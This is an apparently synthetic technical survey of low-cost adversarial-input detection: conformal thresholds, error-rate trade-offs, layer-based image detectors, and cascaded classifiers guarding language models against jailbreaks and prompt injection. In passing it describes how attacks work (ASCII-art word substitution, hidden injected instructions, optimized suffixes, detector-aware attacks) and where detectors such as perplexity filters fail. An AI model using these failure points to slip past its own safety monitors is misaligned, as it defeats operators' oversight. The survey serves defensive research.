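# Low-cost detection of adversarial inputs with anomaly scores and adaptive thresholds

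## Adversarial inputs, anomaly scores and thresholds

An adversarial input is an input built to make a machine learning model err or misbehave. The classic examples are images. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning how researchers fooled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. In other well-known cases, a model has mistaken a stop sign for a speed limit sign, although a person would still recognize it.

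Attackers can exploit language models through their prompts. A jailbreak prompt is a request worded so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. In NIST's example, a chatbot refuses a harmful request in plain English but supplies the information when the attacker replaces a forbidden word with a drawing of that word made of keyboard characters. In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in web pages and documents that a model will read while working for someone else.

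A separate detector can guard a model by giving each input an anomaly score, which is higher the less the input resembles benign ones (ordinary inputs with no attack in them), and flagging every input whose score is above a threshold. The operator can then refuse the input, send it to a closer check or pass it to a person. The detector has to use little compute because it scores every input. Ordinary traffic also changes, so a threshold may become unsuitable over time. Researchers have therefore paired scores that take little compute with thresholds that adjust during use. They disagree about whether this combination stays accurate with little extra computation, especially once attackers try to exploit the adjustment.

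### Why detect attacks instead of retraining the model

The main alternative to detection is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial inputs and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. NIST counts this among the most promising defences, but warns that it trades accuracy for robustness. It also takes a lot of computation. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give these drawbacks as a reason to build a detector for image classifiers instead. A detector leaves the model unchanged, and the operator can make it stricter or laxer by adjusting a single threshold.

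Adversarial training and detection can also be used together. Yun and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which an attack fails because the model stays correct or the detector flags the input. Adding their detector to an adversarially trained classifier raised its robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08%, and the attack in that test took the detector into account.

A more general argument also supports monitoring inputs during use. In a news item of 9 June 2026, NIST announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST takes the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, which makes it less plausible that one round of training could secure them. The proof does not show that any particular detector works.

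### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs it flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Yun and colleagues tested their detector on the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that perturbs an image in a single step. The detector caught 86.79% of the attacked images at an FPR of 5%, but only 57.67% at an FPR of 1%.

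Many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random adversarial input scores above a random benign one, so 50% means guessing and 100% means perfect separation. A high AUROC can be misleading when the FPR must be very low. For example, if 1% of benign inputs score above every attack and the other 99% score below every attack, the AUROC is 99%, but the detector detects no attacks at any FPR under 1%.

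Robust accuracy has a similar weakness. It means little without the FPR, since a detector that flags every input has a robust accuracy of 100%. In Yun and colleagues' test on the same one-step attack, raising the FPR from 5% to 50% increased robust accuracy from 90.80% to 99.96%, but reduced the share of benign images that the system both classified correctly and let through from 88.71% to 48.80%.

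### Rare attacks and the number of false alarms

Suppose a service receives one million inputs a day, 100 of them attacks, and its detector has a TPR of 90%. The detector flags 90 of the attacks. At an FPR of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 benign inputs, so under 1% of the flagged inputs are attacks. At an FPR of 0.05%, it flags only about 500 benign inputs, and about 15% of the flagged inputs are attacks.

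| FPR | False alarms a day | Attacks flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 90 | 2.3% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

Catching more attacks hardly changes this. With a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 1%, still only 1% of flags are real attacks. Holding the TPR at 90% in every row of the table is also optimistic, because a stricter threshold on a real detector misses more attacks.

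The two middle rows are for systems that the AI company Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks of its Claude models. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) raised refusals by 19 in a random sample of 5,000 conversations (0.38%). Its successor, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), lowered the rate to 0.05% of production traffic. Both rates cover all traffic, not just benign traffic, but the difference is small when attacks are this rare.

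NIST reports that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake pages that steal passwords) marked 4,600 inputs as uncertain and left them to security analysts. Researchers reviewed these inputs and found that 100 were adversarial. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks, such as cropping or blurring the image, and none of the optimization methods common in the research literature.

The best FPR for an operator to choose depends on how common attacks are. Yun and colleagues compute overall accuracy as (1 − p) × C + p × R, where p is the share of inputs that are attacks, C is the accuracy of the whole system on benign inputs and R is its robust accuracy. If p could be anything, their lower bound on overall accuracy is highest at an FPR of 10%. If attacks make up at most 1% of inputs, an FPR of 1% is the best of the settings they tried. The calculation weights missed attacks and false alarms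 equally, which may suit an image classifier but hardly suits a service where a missed attack could mean giving help with weapons.

### The standard fixed threshold

Anomaly scores have no natural unit. A score of 7.3 does not tell an operator how often benign inputs score higher, and Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, observe that practitioners often pick a threshold by intuition or by looking at a plot. The standard remedy comes from conformal prediction, a set of statistical methods that turn arbitrary scores into decisions with a known error rate. The operator collects n benign inputs that played no part in building the score (the calibration set), scores them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the target for the FPR is a, the threshold is the score at rank

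k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The detector flags a new input if its score is higher than that. With 999 calibration scores and a target of 1%, k is 990.

The rule works if the calibration scores and the new benign score are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any of the probabilities. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the ranks of exchangeable quantities are uniformly distributed, whatever the distribution of the quantities themselves. So when a new benign score is ranked with the 999 calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The detector flags it only if it lands in the top ten, which has a 1% chance of happening.

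Without exchangeability, the places are not guaranteed to be equally likely, so the argument fails at its first step. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the example of calibrating on pictures from the morning and then running the system in the afternoon, when the light has changed. Such a benign shift can push the real FPR far from its target.

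Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A score made of random noise would satisfy it, with a TPR no better than its FPR. Angelopoulos and Bates set a detector of toxic comments to an FPR of 10% and found that it caught 70% of the toxic ones. The rule controlled the FPR, but they had to measure the TPR because it depended on the score. The guarantee is also an average over all benign traffic, so a detector with an overall FPR of 1% could flag every benign input from a group of users who send 1% of that traffic. An operator can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each group, but each group then needs its own calibration set.

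The size of the calibration set limits how low the target can go. If k is larger than n, no score has that rank, so the threshold is infinite and the detector flags nothing. To avoid this, n must be at least 1/a − 1, so a target of 1% needs at least 99 calibration scores and a target of 0.05% needs at least 1,999. At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the highest score in the set, so a single attack included by mistake among the benign inputs could determine it.

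Using only the minimum number of calibration scores is also risky, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn, and the operator has only one. Angelopoulos and Bates show that the true FPR follows a beta distribution across these sets. For a target of 0.05% and 1,999 scores, their formula gives a chance of about 14% that the true FPR is more than double the target, which in the example above means over 1,000 false alarms a day instead of the expected 500. With 19,999 scores, that chance falls to about one in 200. Their rule of thumb that 1,000 scores suffice for most purposes is based on a target of 10%. For a target of 0.05%, 1,000 scores are too few to give a finite threshold.

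The rule performs about as the theory predicts when the distribution of benign inputs doesn't shift. Yun and colleagues calibrated it on 5,000 benign images for a target false positive rate of 5% and measured a rate of 5.58% on another 5,000.

Hennhöfer and colleagues argue that an operator with many inputs should often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the share of all alerts that are false. With n calibration scores, their method gives each input a p-value of (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as its own) / (n + 1). The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then takes a batch of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k/m times the target, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. On a public dataset, with 1,000 calibration scores and a target of 20%, 18% of the alerts were false and the method found 99% of the anomalies.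 Those anomalies were not attacks, however, and the method needs many calibration scores when attacks are rare. To flag 100 inputs out of a million at the same target, the hundredth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.00002, which requires at least 49,999 calibration scores.

### What detection costs

Papers measure overhead as the additional computation, delay, memory or energy that detection requires beyond running the model alone. Computation is the number of additional arithmetic operations per input. Delay is the additional time before the user gets an answer, which can differ from the operation count if the detector works in parallel with the model. Memory includes the detector's parameters and any reference data it stores, and energy matters most on battery-powered devices. In a cascade, a check that uses little compute passes suspicious inputs to one that uses more, so the overhead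 depends largely on the share of inputs passed on. In one of the cascades that Cunningham and colleagues built, about 10% of traffic went to a second classifier that used roughly three times as much compute as the first, so the first accounted for about 77% of the total compute.

These measures can rank detectors differently. Yun and colleagues compared their detector with an older one that relies on a graph of stored examples. Theirs needed more operations (0.491 billion versus 0.286 billion) but fewer parameters (2.59 million versus 8.33 million). The reported overhead depends just as much on the baseline. Yun and colleagues' detector had 1.49 times as many parameters as the classifier it protected, but that classifier was small. Sharma and colleagues reported that their system added 23.7% to the computation of the language model it guarded. The fortyfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues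 report is relative to another of their own detectors.

NIST lists energy-latency attacks, which interfere with a service by increasing the energy or time it uses. The attacker only needs to be able to send the service inputs.

### What attackers may know

"Adaptive" has two unrelated meanings in this field. An adaptive threshold is one the system updates during use, based on recent scores, labels or machine load. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimizes against it. "Detector-aware attacker" is a clearer name for someone who does this, and such an attacker can also target a detector with a fixed threshold.

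The attackers with the least knowledge are unaware of the detector, but they may still know a great deal about the model. In what Yun and colleagues call the limited-knowledge setting, these attackers have full access to the classifier. Most published detection rates come from tests of this kind.

Attackers at the next level see only outputs, which they use to adjust their inputs. NIST notes that recent methods can evade a classifier this way, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. When Yun and colleagues ran a 1,000-query attack, robust accuracy was 5.54% for their undefended classifier and 97.62% with the detector in place at a false positive rate of 5%. But that attack used only the classifier's outputs, and a real attacker who also notices which inputs are refused has more information.

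At the highest level, attackers know everything, including the detector's parameters and threshold. NIST calls full knowledge of a system white-box, little or none black-box, and anything in between gray-box. It treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box case. The white-box assumption is meant to test a defence against the worst case, and it changes the results a great deal. At an FPR of 5%, Yun and colleagues' system had a robust accuracy of 99.27% against a standard iterative attack, but between 20.72% and 23.39% against a version that also suppressed the anomaly score.

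The newest edition of NIST's taxonomy, the draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), still classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, along with the attacker's goals and capabilities and the stage of a system's life at which the attack occurs. The draft was published on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems (models that carry out tasks by using tools), and the draft has a new index for them.

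Researchers have proposed four ways to make detection reliable with little computation. Some would compute the anomaly score from signals that the protected model has already produced, which adds almost no computation. Others would run a lightweight check on every input and a more demanding one only on the few that look suspicious. A third group, concerned mainly about changing traffic, would adjust the threshold to follow recent scores so that the false positive rate stays near its target. A fourth would correct the threshold with labelled feedback, since scores alone cannot show whether a flag was right. Critics of all four hold that detection fails once attackers know the detector and optimize against it.

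## The case for using the protected model's own signals

An attack on an image classifier usually has to change the classifier's answer while barely changing the image. Each layer of the classifier computes new values from the previous layer's values, so the small change in the image has to grow somewhere along the chain of layers to produce a different answer. Researchers who build plug-in detectors conclude that the evidence of an attack already exists by the time the classifier answers. Running the model once on an input (a forward pass) produces every layer's values, so the detector only has to check whether those values fit together as they do for benign images.

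Nobody can collect examples of every attack, and a detector trained on known attacks may miss new ones. Benign images are plentiful, and a small module fitted only on them can learn how the protected model's layers normally relate to each other. Any attack that changes the model's answer should disturb that relation.

### From filtering images to reading layers

Early detectors filtered the image. Feature squeezing (2017), for example, reduces the image's colour depth or smooths it, then compares the classifier's predictions before and after. A large change suggests an attack, because the filter usually removes small perturbations. But the filter must be mild enough not to change predictions on benign images, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) that this limits its effectiveness against strong perturbations.

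Other researchers compared a new image's layer values with stored values from known images. Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN, 2018) checks whether the closest stored examples have the same label as the prediction. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID, 2018) measures how quickly the number of neighbours around an image grows as the search widens. A later method, the latent neighbourhood graph (LNG, 2021), links the stored examples into a graph. These methods need memory for the stored data. ResNet-110, a 110-layer classifier, has 1.73 million parameters, and Yun and colleagues calculate that storing 1,024 values for each of 40,000 reference images takes about 24 times as many numbers. Storing a link for every pair of images raises that to 948 times.

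An autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it, needs no stored examples. One trained on benign images tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The detector MagNet used this rebuilding error as a score, but its detection rate depended heavily on the strength of the attack. Liu and colleagues report that it caught every image from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at one strength but only 3% at half that strength.

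Their own detector uses one small autoencoder, with 40,451 parameters, to compute two numbers. The first is the error in rebuilding the image, which exposes strong perturbations. The second is how far the classifier's prediction moves between the original and the rebuilt image, which exposes weak ones. An isolation forest, an algorithm that finds outliers by measuring how quickly random splits separate a point from the rest, uses both numbers to decide whether the input is adversarial.

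Liu and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photos in ten classes. At an FPR of 10%, it caught every attack made with FGSM or projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps instead of one. It caught 79% to 85% of Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attacks, which search for very small perturbations. The test had only 100 benign images. On ImageNet, which has larger photos in 1,000 classes, the average TPR fell to about 82%. If each ImageNet test had as many attacked images as benign ones, the reported precision implies that the detector flagged 14 of the 50 benign images in some tests and 23 in others, an FPR of 28% or 46%. The detector has few parameters, but the classifier has to run a second time on the rebuilt image.

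*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) used random noise instead of a filter or an autoencoder. It measured how far the noise moved the classifier's raw class scores (logits) and its attribution map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. Noise moved the logits of attacked handwritten digits more than those of benign ones, but on CIFAR-10 it moved the logits of attacked images less than those of benign ones.

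PASA's results were just as uneven. Its AUROC averaged 93% on a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 79% for MagNet. On the same classifier, at an FPR of 1%, PASA caught 82.2% of C&W attacks and MagNet caught 57.2%. MagNet did better on the handwritten digits, with 94% to PASA's 83%. On one ImageNet classifier, PASA's AUROC against the weakest setting of an iterative attack was 37%, worse than guessing. Its thresholds came from benign images, but Bhusal and colleagues chose its noise level by trying several on attacked images and keeping the best. The attribution maps also add computation, because each one sums gradients along a path from a baseline image to the input.

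The most accurate detectors of this period used large external models. BEYOND (2022) passes the image and several altered copies of it through a separate pretrained encoder and checks whether the results agree. For ResNet-110, the encoder adds 11.91 times the classifier's own parameters. RLT, by Yun and colleagues, is designed to reach similar accuracy without an external encoder or a stored reference set.

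### The assumption that attacks cause a few large shifts

RLT starts from a hypothesis about where the difference between a benign image and its attacked version grows. Take the average squared difference between the two versions at each layer, and call it d_k for layer k. The growth from one layer to the next is then

A_k = d_(k+1) / d_k,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator so that it is never zero. Yun and colleagues assume that an attack makes this ratio unusually large at a few points in the network, while harmless changes to an image do not.

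The test of this assumption covered 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. Each step between layers had a bound equal to the average growth under random crops, flips and noise plus three standard deviations. Those harmless changes exceeded at least one bound 3.57% of the time. Attacks did so 87.51% of the time, and the largest growth ratio at any single step made up 70% of the total growth on average.

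The largest shift most often occurred at the last step before the output in CIFAR-10 classifiers, but at the very first step in two of the ImageNet classifiers, so a detector needs to monitor more than one layer. Nearly a quarter of C&W images stayed within every bound. The hypothesis therefore describes a strong tendency with exceptions, which is how Yun and colleagues present it.

### How RLT computes its score

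The ratio A_k requires both versions of the image, and a detector in use sees only one. RLT therefore replaces the missing benign version with a prediction. For each intermediate layer k, a small network R_k, trained on benign images, estimates that layer's values z_k from the values of the last feature layer, z_L. The recovery error is

e_k = ‖z_k − R_k(z_L)‖².

On a benign image the last layer and the earlier ones agree and the errors are small. On an attacked image the last layer has moved much further than the early ones, so the values recovered from it do not match. The recovery score, RT, combines the size of the errors with how concentrated they are:

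RT = (log m − H(softmax(e))) × log(mean of e),

where m is the number of layers checked and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the errors are spread. If all layers have the same error, the first factor is zero. It rises as the error gathers in a few layers, as the hypothesis predicts.

When Yun and colleagues removed the factor for the size of the errors, the average AUROC fell by 10.02 points, compared with only 1.04 points when they removed the concentration factor. Most of RT's accuracy therefore comes from the size of the errors, and checking for a few large shifts adds rather little.

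The second score, LT, measures how unstable the output is. RLT applies several mild transformations to the image, which it has learned from benign data, and runs the classifier on the results. For each transformation g, let Δout_g be the squared distance between the original predicted class (written as a probability of one for that class and zero for the others) and the new class probabilities. Let Δmid_g be the average squared change in the intermediate layers. With p for the original class probabilities and ε for a tiny constant,

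LT = average over g of [log(H(p) × Δout_g + ε) − log(Δmid_g + ε)].

The LT score is high when a transformation barely changes the intermediate values but still changes the output a lot. Benign images are normally farther from the decision boundary, so small shifts affect their output less. LT can also help when the layer shifts look normal. About two in five of the C&W images that stayed within every growth bound had an LT score outside the benign range.

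RLT then puts the two scores on a common scale. It finds what share of benign images score lower and converts that share into the matching value of a standard normal distribution, so a median score becomes 0 and one at the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. The final anomaly score is the sum of the two squares:

RLT = RT_norm² + LT_norm².

Benign images average about 2 on this scale, and an image at the 97.5th percentile on both scores gets 7.7. Squaring makes an unusually low score count as much as an unusually high one. This may help detect attacks that make the classifier give a wrong answer with very high confidence, since low entropy lowers LT.

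Fitting all this takes three separate sets of benign images. In the calibration test on CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues used 40,000 images to train the recovery networks and transformations, 5,000 to fix the percentile scale and another 5,000 to set the threshold. The recovery networks make smaller errors on images they trained on, so a threshold set on those images would be too low and would flag too many new benign images.

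### Results on standard attacks

The table gives AUROC in per cent, from tests where the attacker did not know about the detector. AutoAttack is a standard bundle of four attacks, and Square Attack uses only the classifier's outputs. Except in the C&W column, the detectors that learn from attacks had not trained on the attack being tested.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, Square | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, C&W |
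|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 61.55 | 52.12 | 59.46 | 89.16 | 78.00 | 68.91 |
| LNG | 98.51 | 58.47 | 94.71 | 96.85 | 89.61 | 86.05 |
| BEYOND | 98.89 | 99.16 | 99.27 | 97.59 | 96.26 | 95.46 |
| RLT | 99.85 | 99.99 | 95.95 | 97.60 | 99.99 | 91.19 |

RLT far outperforms the nearest-neighbour detector and roughly matches BEYOND, which needs about eight times as many additional parameters. It does worse than BEYOND on Square Attack and on C&W attacks against ImageNet. In both cases LT alone did better than its combination with the recovery score (97.47% and 94.06%). On ImageNet, RLT also does worse than LNG (99.53%) and LID (99.24%) when those detectors can train on FGSM examples.

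These figures somewhat overstate how well the detector works. The FGSM attacks in the table had a perturbation limit of 0.05 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1), and weaker perturbations are harder to detect. The TPR of under 58% at an FPR of 1%, given earlier, was for a limit of about 0.03.

The AutoAttack AUROC of 99.99% is harder to explain. In a separate test at the usual limit of 0.03, RLT caught 88.86% of AutoAttack images at an FPR of 5% and only 93.87% at an FPR of 50%. Those rates allow an AUROC of at most about 97%. The two tests presumably used different sets of attacked images, and the separate test is the better guide for an operator who needs few false alarms.

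### Cost compared with a forward pass

RLT needs 0.491 billion operations and 2.59 million parameters, compared with 0.715 billion and 20.62 million for BEYOND. A more useful comparison is with the classifier itself, ResNet-110, whose layer sizes imply about 0.25 billion multiply-additions for a 32×32 image. RLT therefore adds the equivalent of about two forward passes, or about one if multiplications and additions are counted separately. It reuses values that the model has already computed, but in this configuration it still at least doubles both the computation and the number of parameters.

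The LT score requires extra forward passes, because the classifier must also process a transformed copy of the image for each transformation. With four transformations, these passes alone would take about a billion multiply-additions. That is more than the published total, which must therefore be based on fewer transformations or leave out some of the passes. One transformation would probably be enough, since using one to three instead of four changed LT's average AUROC by at most 0.12 points.

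The recovery networks can also be made smaller. Against PGD on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photos in 100 classes), reducing them from 2.98 to 0.04 times the parameters of ResNet-110 lowered the AUROC only from 99.84% to 99.63%. Detection suffered more on a small MobileNet classifier, where reducing the networks from 1.89 to 0.07 times the classifier's size lowered the AUROC from 97.37% to 87.66%.

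Larger classifiers make the relative overhead smaller. On a vision transformer, a newer kind of image model, Yun and colleagues used 80 recovery networks that together had about a third as many parameters as the model. But detection was less reliable there. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 84.54% against PGD and 88.18% against FGSM, where the much older LID reached 91.05%.

### Calibration and changes in benign images

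RLT's false positive rate stayed close to its 5% target with 5,000 calibration images but varied more with smaller sets. Over 100 random sets of 100 images, the rate averaged 5.25% but exceeded about 8.3% in one set out of 20. With 1,000 images per set, it exceeded 6.2% in one set out of 20.

Those images all came from the same source as the calibration set. Yun and colleagues then altered the benign images in five ways. They first kept the old threshold, then set a new one from images with the same alteration.

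| Change to benign images | FPR with the old threshold | FPR after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

Changes in brightness and contrast hardly affected false alarms, but the detector flagged nearly four in five benign pixelated images. A new threshold fixed this without retraining, which supports the claim that a detector fitted on benign data is easy to maintain. However, someone must notice the change and collect benign images from the new conditions. The test measured only false alarms, and a threshold high enough to let through 95% of pixelated images might let through more attacks too.

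A related experiment gives some idea of how much detection falls when the threshold is set on more kinds of benign images. It used LT and the layer growth A_k, which can't be computed in practice because it needs the unperturbed original. A threshold set only on cropped images detected 96.12% of attacks but flagged over a fifth of flipped or noisy benign images. Setting it on all three kinds brought the false positive rate for each close to 5% but lowered detection to 88.41%.

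### Predicting late layers from early ones

Layer regression, a detector from 2024, reverses the direction of RLT's recovery test. A small network with two hidden layers predicts the classifier's final feature vector from slices of values in three fairly early layers. The anomaly score is the squared error of this prediction. A perturbation barely changes the early layers, so the prediction stays close to what the benign image would give, while the actual final features move away from it.

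The choice of early layers involves a trade-off. Values from the start of the network contain little of the perturbation, but a small network cannot predict the final features well from them. Values from near the end make the prediction easy, but the attack has already changed them. In a test with PGD on one transformer classifier, the AUROC was 69.7% with the first layer, 86.7% with the fifth to seventh, and 56.7% with a layer near the end. The developers picked the layers that worked best against attacks, so the design depended partly on attack data, even though the network trained only on benign images.

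Across seven attacks on six classifiers, the detector's AUROC averaged 98.2% on ImageNet and 97.0% on CIFAR-100, with a lowest single result of 84.6%. Scoring an image took 0.4 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card, compared with 143 milliseconds for the next most accurate detector in the test, VLAD, which uses a separate vision-language model. The same approach reached 93% on attacks against video classifiers, slightly ahead of VLAD's 91%, and 99% on one speech recognizer.

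The speed is impressive, but most of the methods in the comparison were weak. Five of the seven were designed to clean up images, and the developers turned them into detectors by checking whether the prediction changed. Several performed no better than guessing. The comparison left out BEYOND and the nearest-neighbour methods. It also didn't report detection rates at a low FPR or test attackers who target the detector. RLT loses most of its robust accuracy against such attackers.

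### Counting suspicious features in a vision-language model

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) extends the approach to models that give text answers to questions about images. The attacks perturb an image so that the model describes something that isn't there. The detector, SAEgis, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's values as many features, only a few of which are active at once. This one has 32,768 features, with 64 active for each image patch. It learned them by reconstructing layer values for 500,000 samples, none of them attacks.

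Reconstruction error, which earlier autoencoder detectors used as the anomaly score, hardly differed between benign and attacked images. This counts against the view that a module fitted on benign data is enough, because the researchers found a useful signal only after comparing 800 benign images with 100 attacked ones. For each feature, they multiplied its strongest activation in an image by the logarithm of one plus the number of patches where it was active. They kept the 256 features for which the average of this product rose most under attack. The anomaly score is the average number of those features active per patch, and the threshold is set on 100 benign images for a target false positive rate of 2%.

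As few as ten attacked images gave usable results. The choice of layer mattered more than the number of images. The researchers first used the layer that passes visual information to the language model. When they selected features with an older attack and tested on a newer one, using this layer alone caught 35% of attacks on one dataset, compared with 91% for the first block of the vision encoder. Averaging the scores from three layers raised the share caught to 99%.

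The most informative comparison is with a simpler method that checks whether a layer's raw values are closer to the average benign image or the average attacked one. Using three layers, this method did slightly better than SAEgis when the training and test images came from the same dataset, but it transferred badly. In one test, after selection and calibration on medical images, it flagged about 96% of benign everyday photos. SAEgis flagged far fewer, but its FPR reached about 22% in one transfer from medical images to ordinary ones, eleven times the target. (Both rates are calculated from the reported precision, since half the test images were attacks.) Sparse features seem to reduce the effect of benign shift without removing the need to recalibrate. The added computation is supposed to be minimal, but the experiments did not measure it.

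### Detecting attacks without the model's internal values

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FeatureLens* that a detector does not need the protected model, and that relying on one model's internal values makes a detector hard to interpret and hard to move to another model. Their detector computes 51 numbers from the image alone. Nine describe how the image's energy is spread over fine and coarse patterns, 39 describe the strength and direction of changes in brightness, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images. A shallow classifier with between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

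When training and test attacks matched, accuracy was between about 98% and 99.9%. When they differed, the best version averaged about 95%. The method also worked on images perturbed to jailbreak a vision-language model, with accuracy rising from 86.82% at the smallest perturbation to 98.20% when perturbation size was unlimited.

If simple image statistics can separate standard attacks from benign images this well, a high AUROC on the same attacks is not strong evidence that a detector has to read the model's layers. But Yang and colleagues trained their classifiers on attacked images, which RLT and layer regression do not need for fitting, and the threshold did not always work on new attacks. After training on C&W attacks, one version had an AUROC of 99.25% on a ready-made set of adversarial ImageNet images but an accuracy of only 89.84%. The scores still separated adversarial from benign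 images almost perfectly, so most of the errors came from a misplaced threshold.

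## The case for a cheap first check and a costlier second one

A detector that must rarely refuse benign inputs needs a strict threshold, which makes it miss attacks. Teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies argue that this trade-off becomes much milder if a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) likens this to escalating a request to a manager. The first check can flag many benign inputs, because the people who sent them will usually notice at most a short delay. It can therefore be small and fairly inaccurate. The more accurate second classifier needs a lot of compute, but it runs on only a small share of the traffic.

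In Anthropic's test on live traffic, the first check escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the service with a million inputs a day described earlier would run 55,000 second checks and refuse 500 inputs. If it refused everything the first check flagged, it would refuse all 55,000.

OpenAI has used a similar arrangement to prevent biological misuse. According to *Exstill* (2026), a fast classifier on GPT-5's thinking models flags content on the topic, and a reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the response.

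### Error rates and costs of a cascade

In *Agentic Security* (2026), the system flags an input only when both checks fire, so if their errors are independent, their detection rates multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates. Suppose the first check catches 99% of attacks and flags 5% of benign inputs, and the second catches 95% and flags 1%. Together they catch 94% of attacks and flag 0.05% of benign inputs. Compared with using the first check alone, this cuts false alarms a hundredfold but misses about 5% more of all attacks.

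The calculation fails if both checks make the same mistakes. *Agentic Security* gives the example of one model used twice with different prompts. In the worst case, the second check repeats every error of the first, and the cascade is no more accurate than the first check alone.

A cascade also can't catch an attack that the first check lets through. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this effect using malicious web requests rather than inputs to an AI model. A model called Jev, used alone, escalated 99% of one family of attacks that was missing from its training data. That share fell to 19% when a simple classifier based on short text sequences (n-grams) chose which 20% of traffic Jev would examine. It was 79% with ModernBERT, a small language model, as the first stage, and 97% with a set of rules built without any attack data. But the cascade that used the rules caught only 29% of another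 kind of attack, most of which the rules scored zero, as they did most benign traffic.

The cost of a cascade is simple to derive. Let c₁ be the cost of the first check on one input, c₂ the cost of the second, and f the share of inputs escalated. Every input incurs the first cost and a share f also incurs the second, so the average cost per input is

C = c₁ + f × c₂.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used this formula with f measured on harmless inputs only, since attacks are too rare to affect the average much. Compared with running the second check on everything, a cascade divides the cost by

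c₂ / C = 1 / (c₁/c₂ + f).

If the first check escalates a fraction f of inputs, it can cut costs by at most a factor of 1/f compared with running the second check on every input, even if the first check is free. Escalating 5% of inputs therefore limits the saving to 20-fold. The second check accounts for most of the cost once it is more than 1/f times as expensive as the first. *Escalate or Close* calculates this threshold as 20 times when 5% of inputs are escalated and 100 times when 1% are. When the first check costs almost nothing, the operator can save more only by escalating fewer inputs or using a less expensive second check.

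### Perplexity and small text classifiers

One of the earliest candidates for a first check on language models was perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, computed its logarithm as

−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and p is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. At the time, the best-known automated jailbreaks added a string of 20 optimized tokens to a request. These strings looked like gibberish, so their perplexity was very high.

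Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plain harmful requests. Across five models, the filter caught at least 99% of the prompts with an optimized string, and a version that checked windows of ten tokens caught all of them. But the filters also flagged 6.3% and 8.9% of ordinary instructions. Jain and colleagues considered dropping about one benign request in ten untenable and suggested passing high-perplexity prompts to other defences, as a cascade does.

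*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that checking perplexity takes almost no extra compute, because the protected model computes token probabilities anyway. It also predicts that the check will work only on attacks that people can't read, and later evidence supports this. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of fluently written attacks at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attacks had succeeded. A cascade that used this detector as its first check would not have sent any of them to the second.

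Small text classifiers learn from labelled examples, so they can respond to what a prompt means. They don't need the protected model's internal values, so companies that only rent access to a model can use them. They can also finish before the protected model starts on the prompt. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives a delay of roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds for guard models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that write out their verdict as text, and says smaller classifiers are substantially faster.

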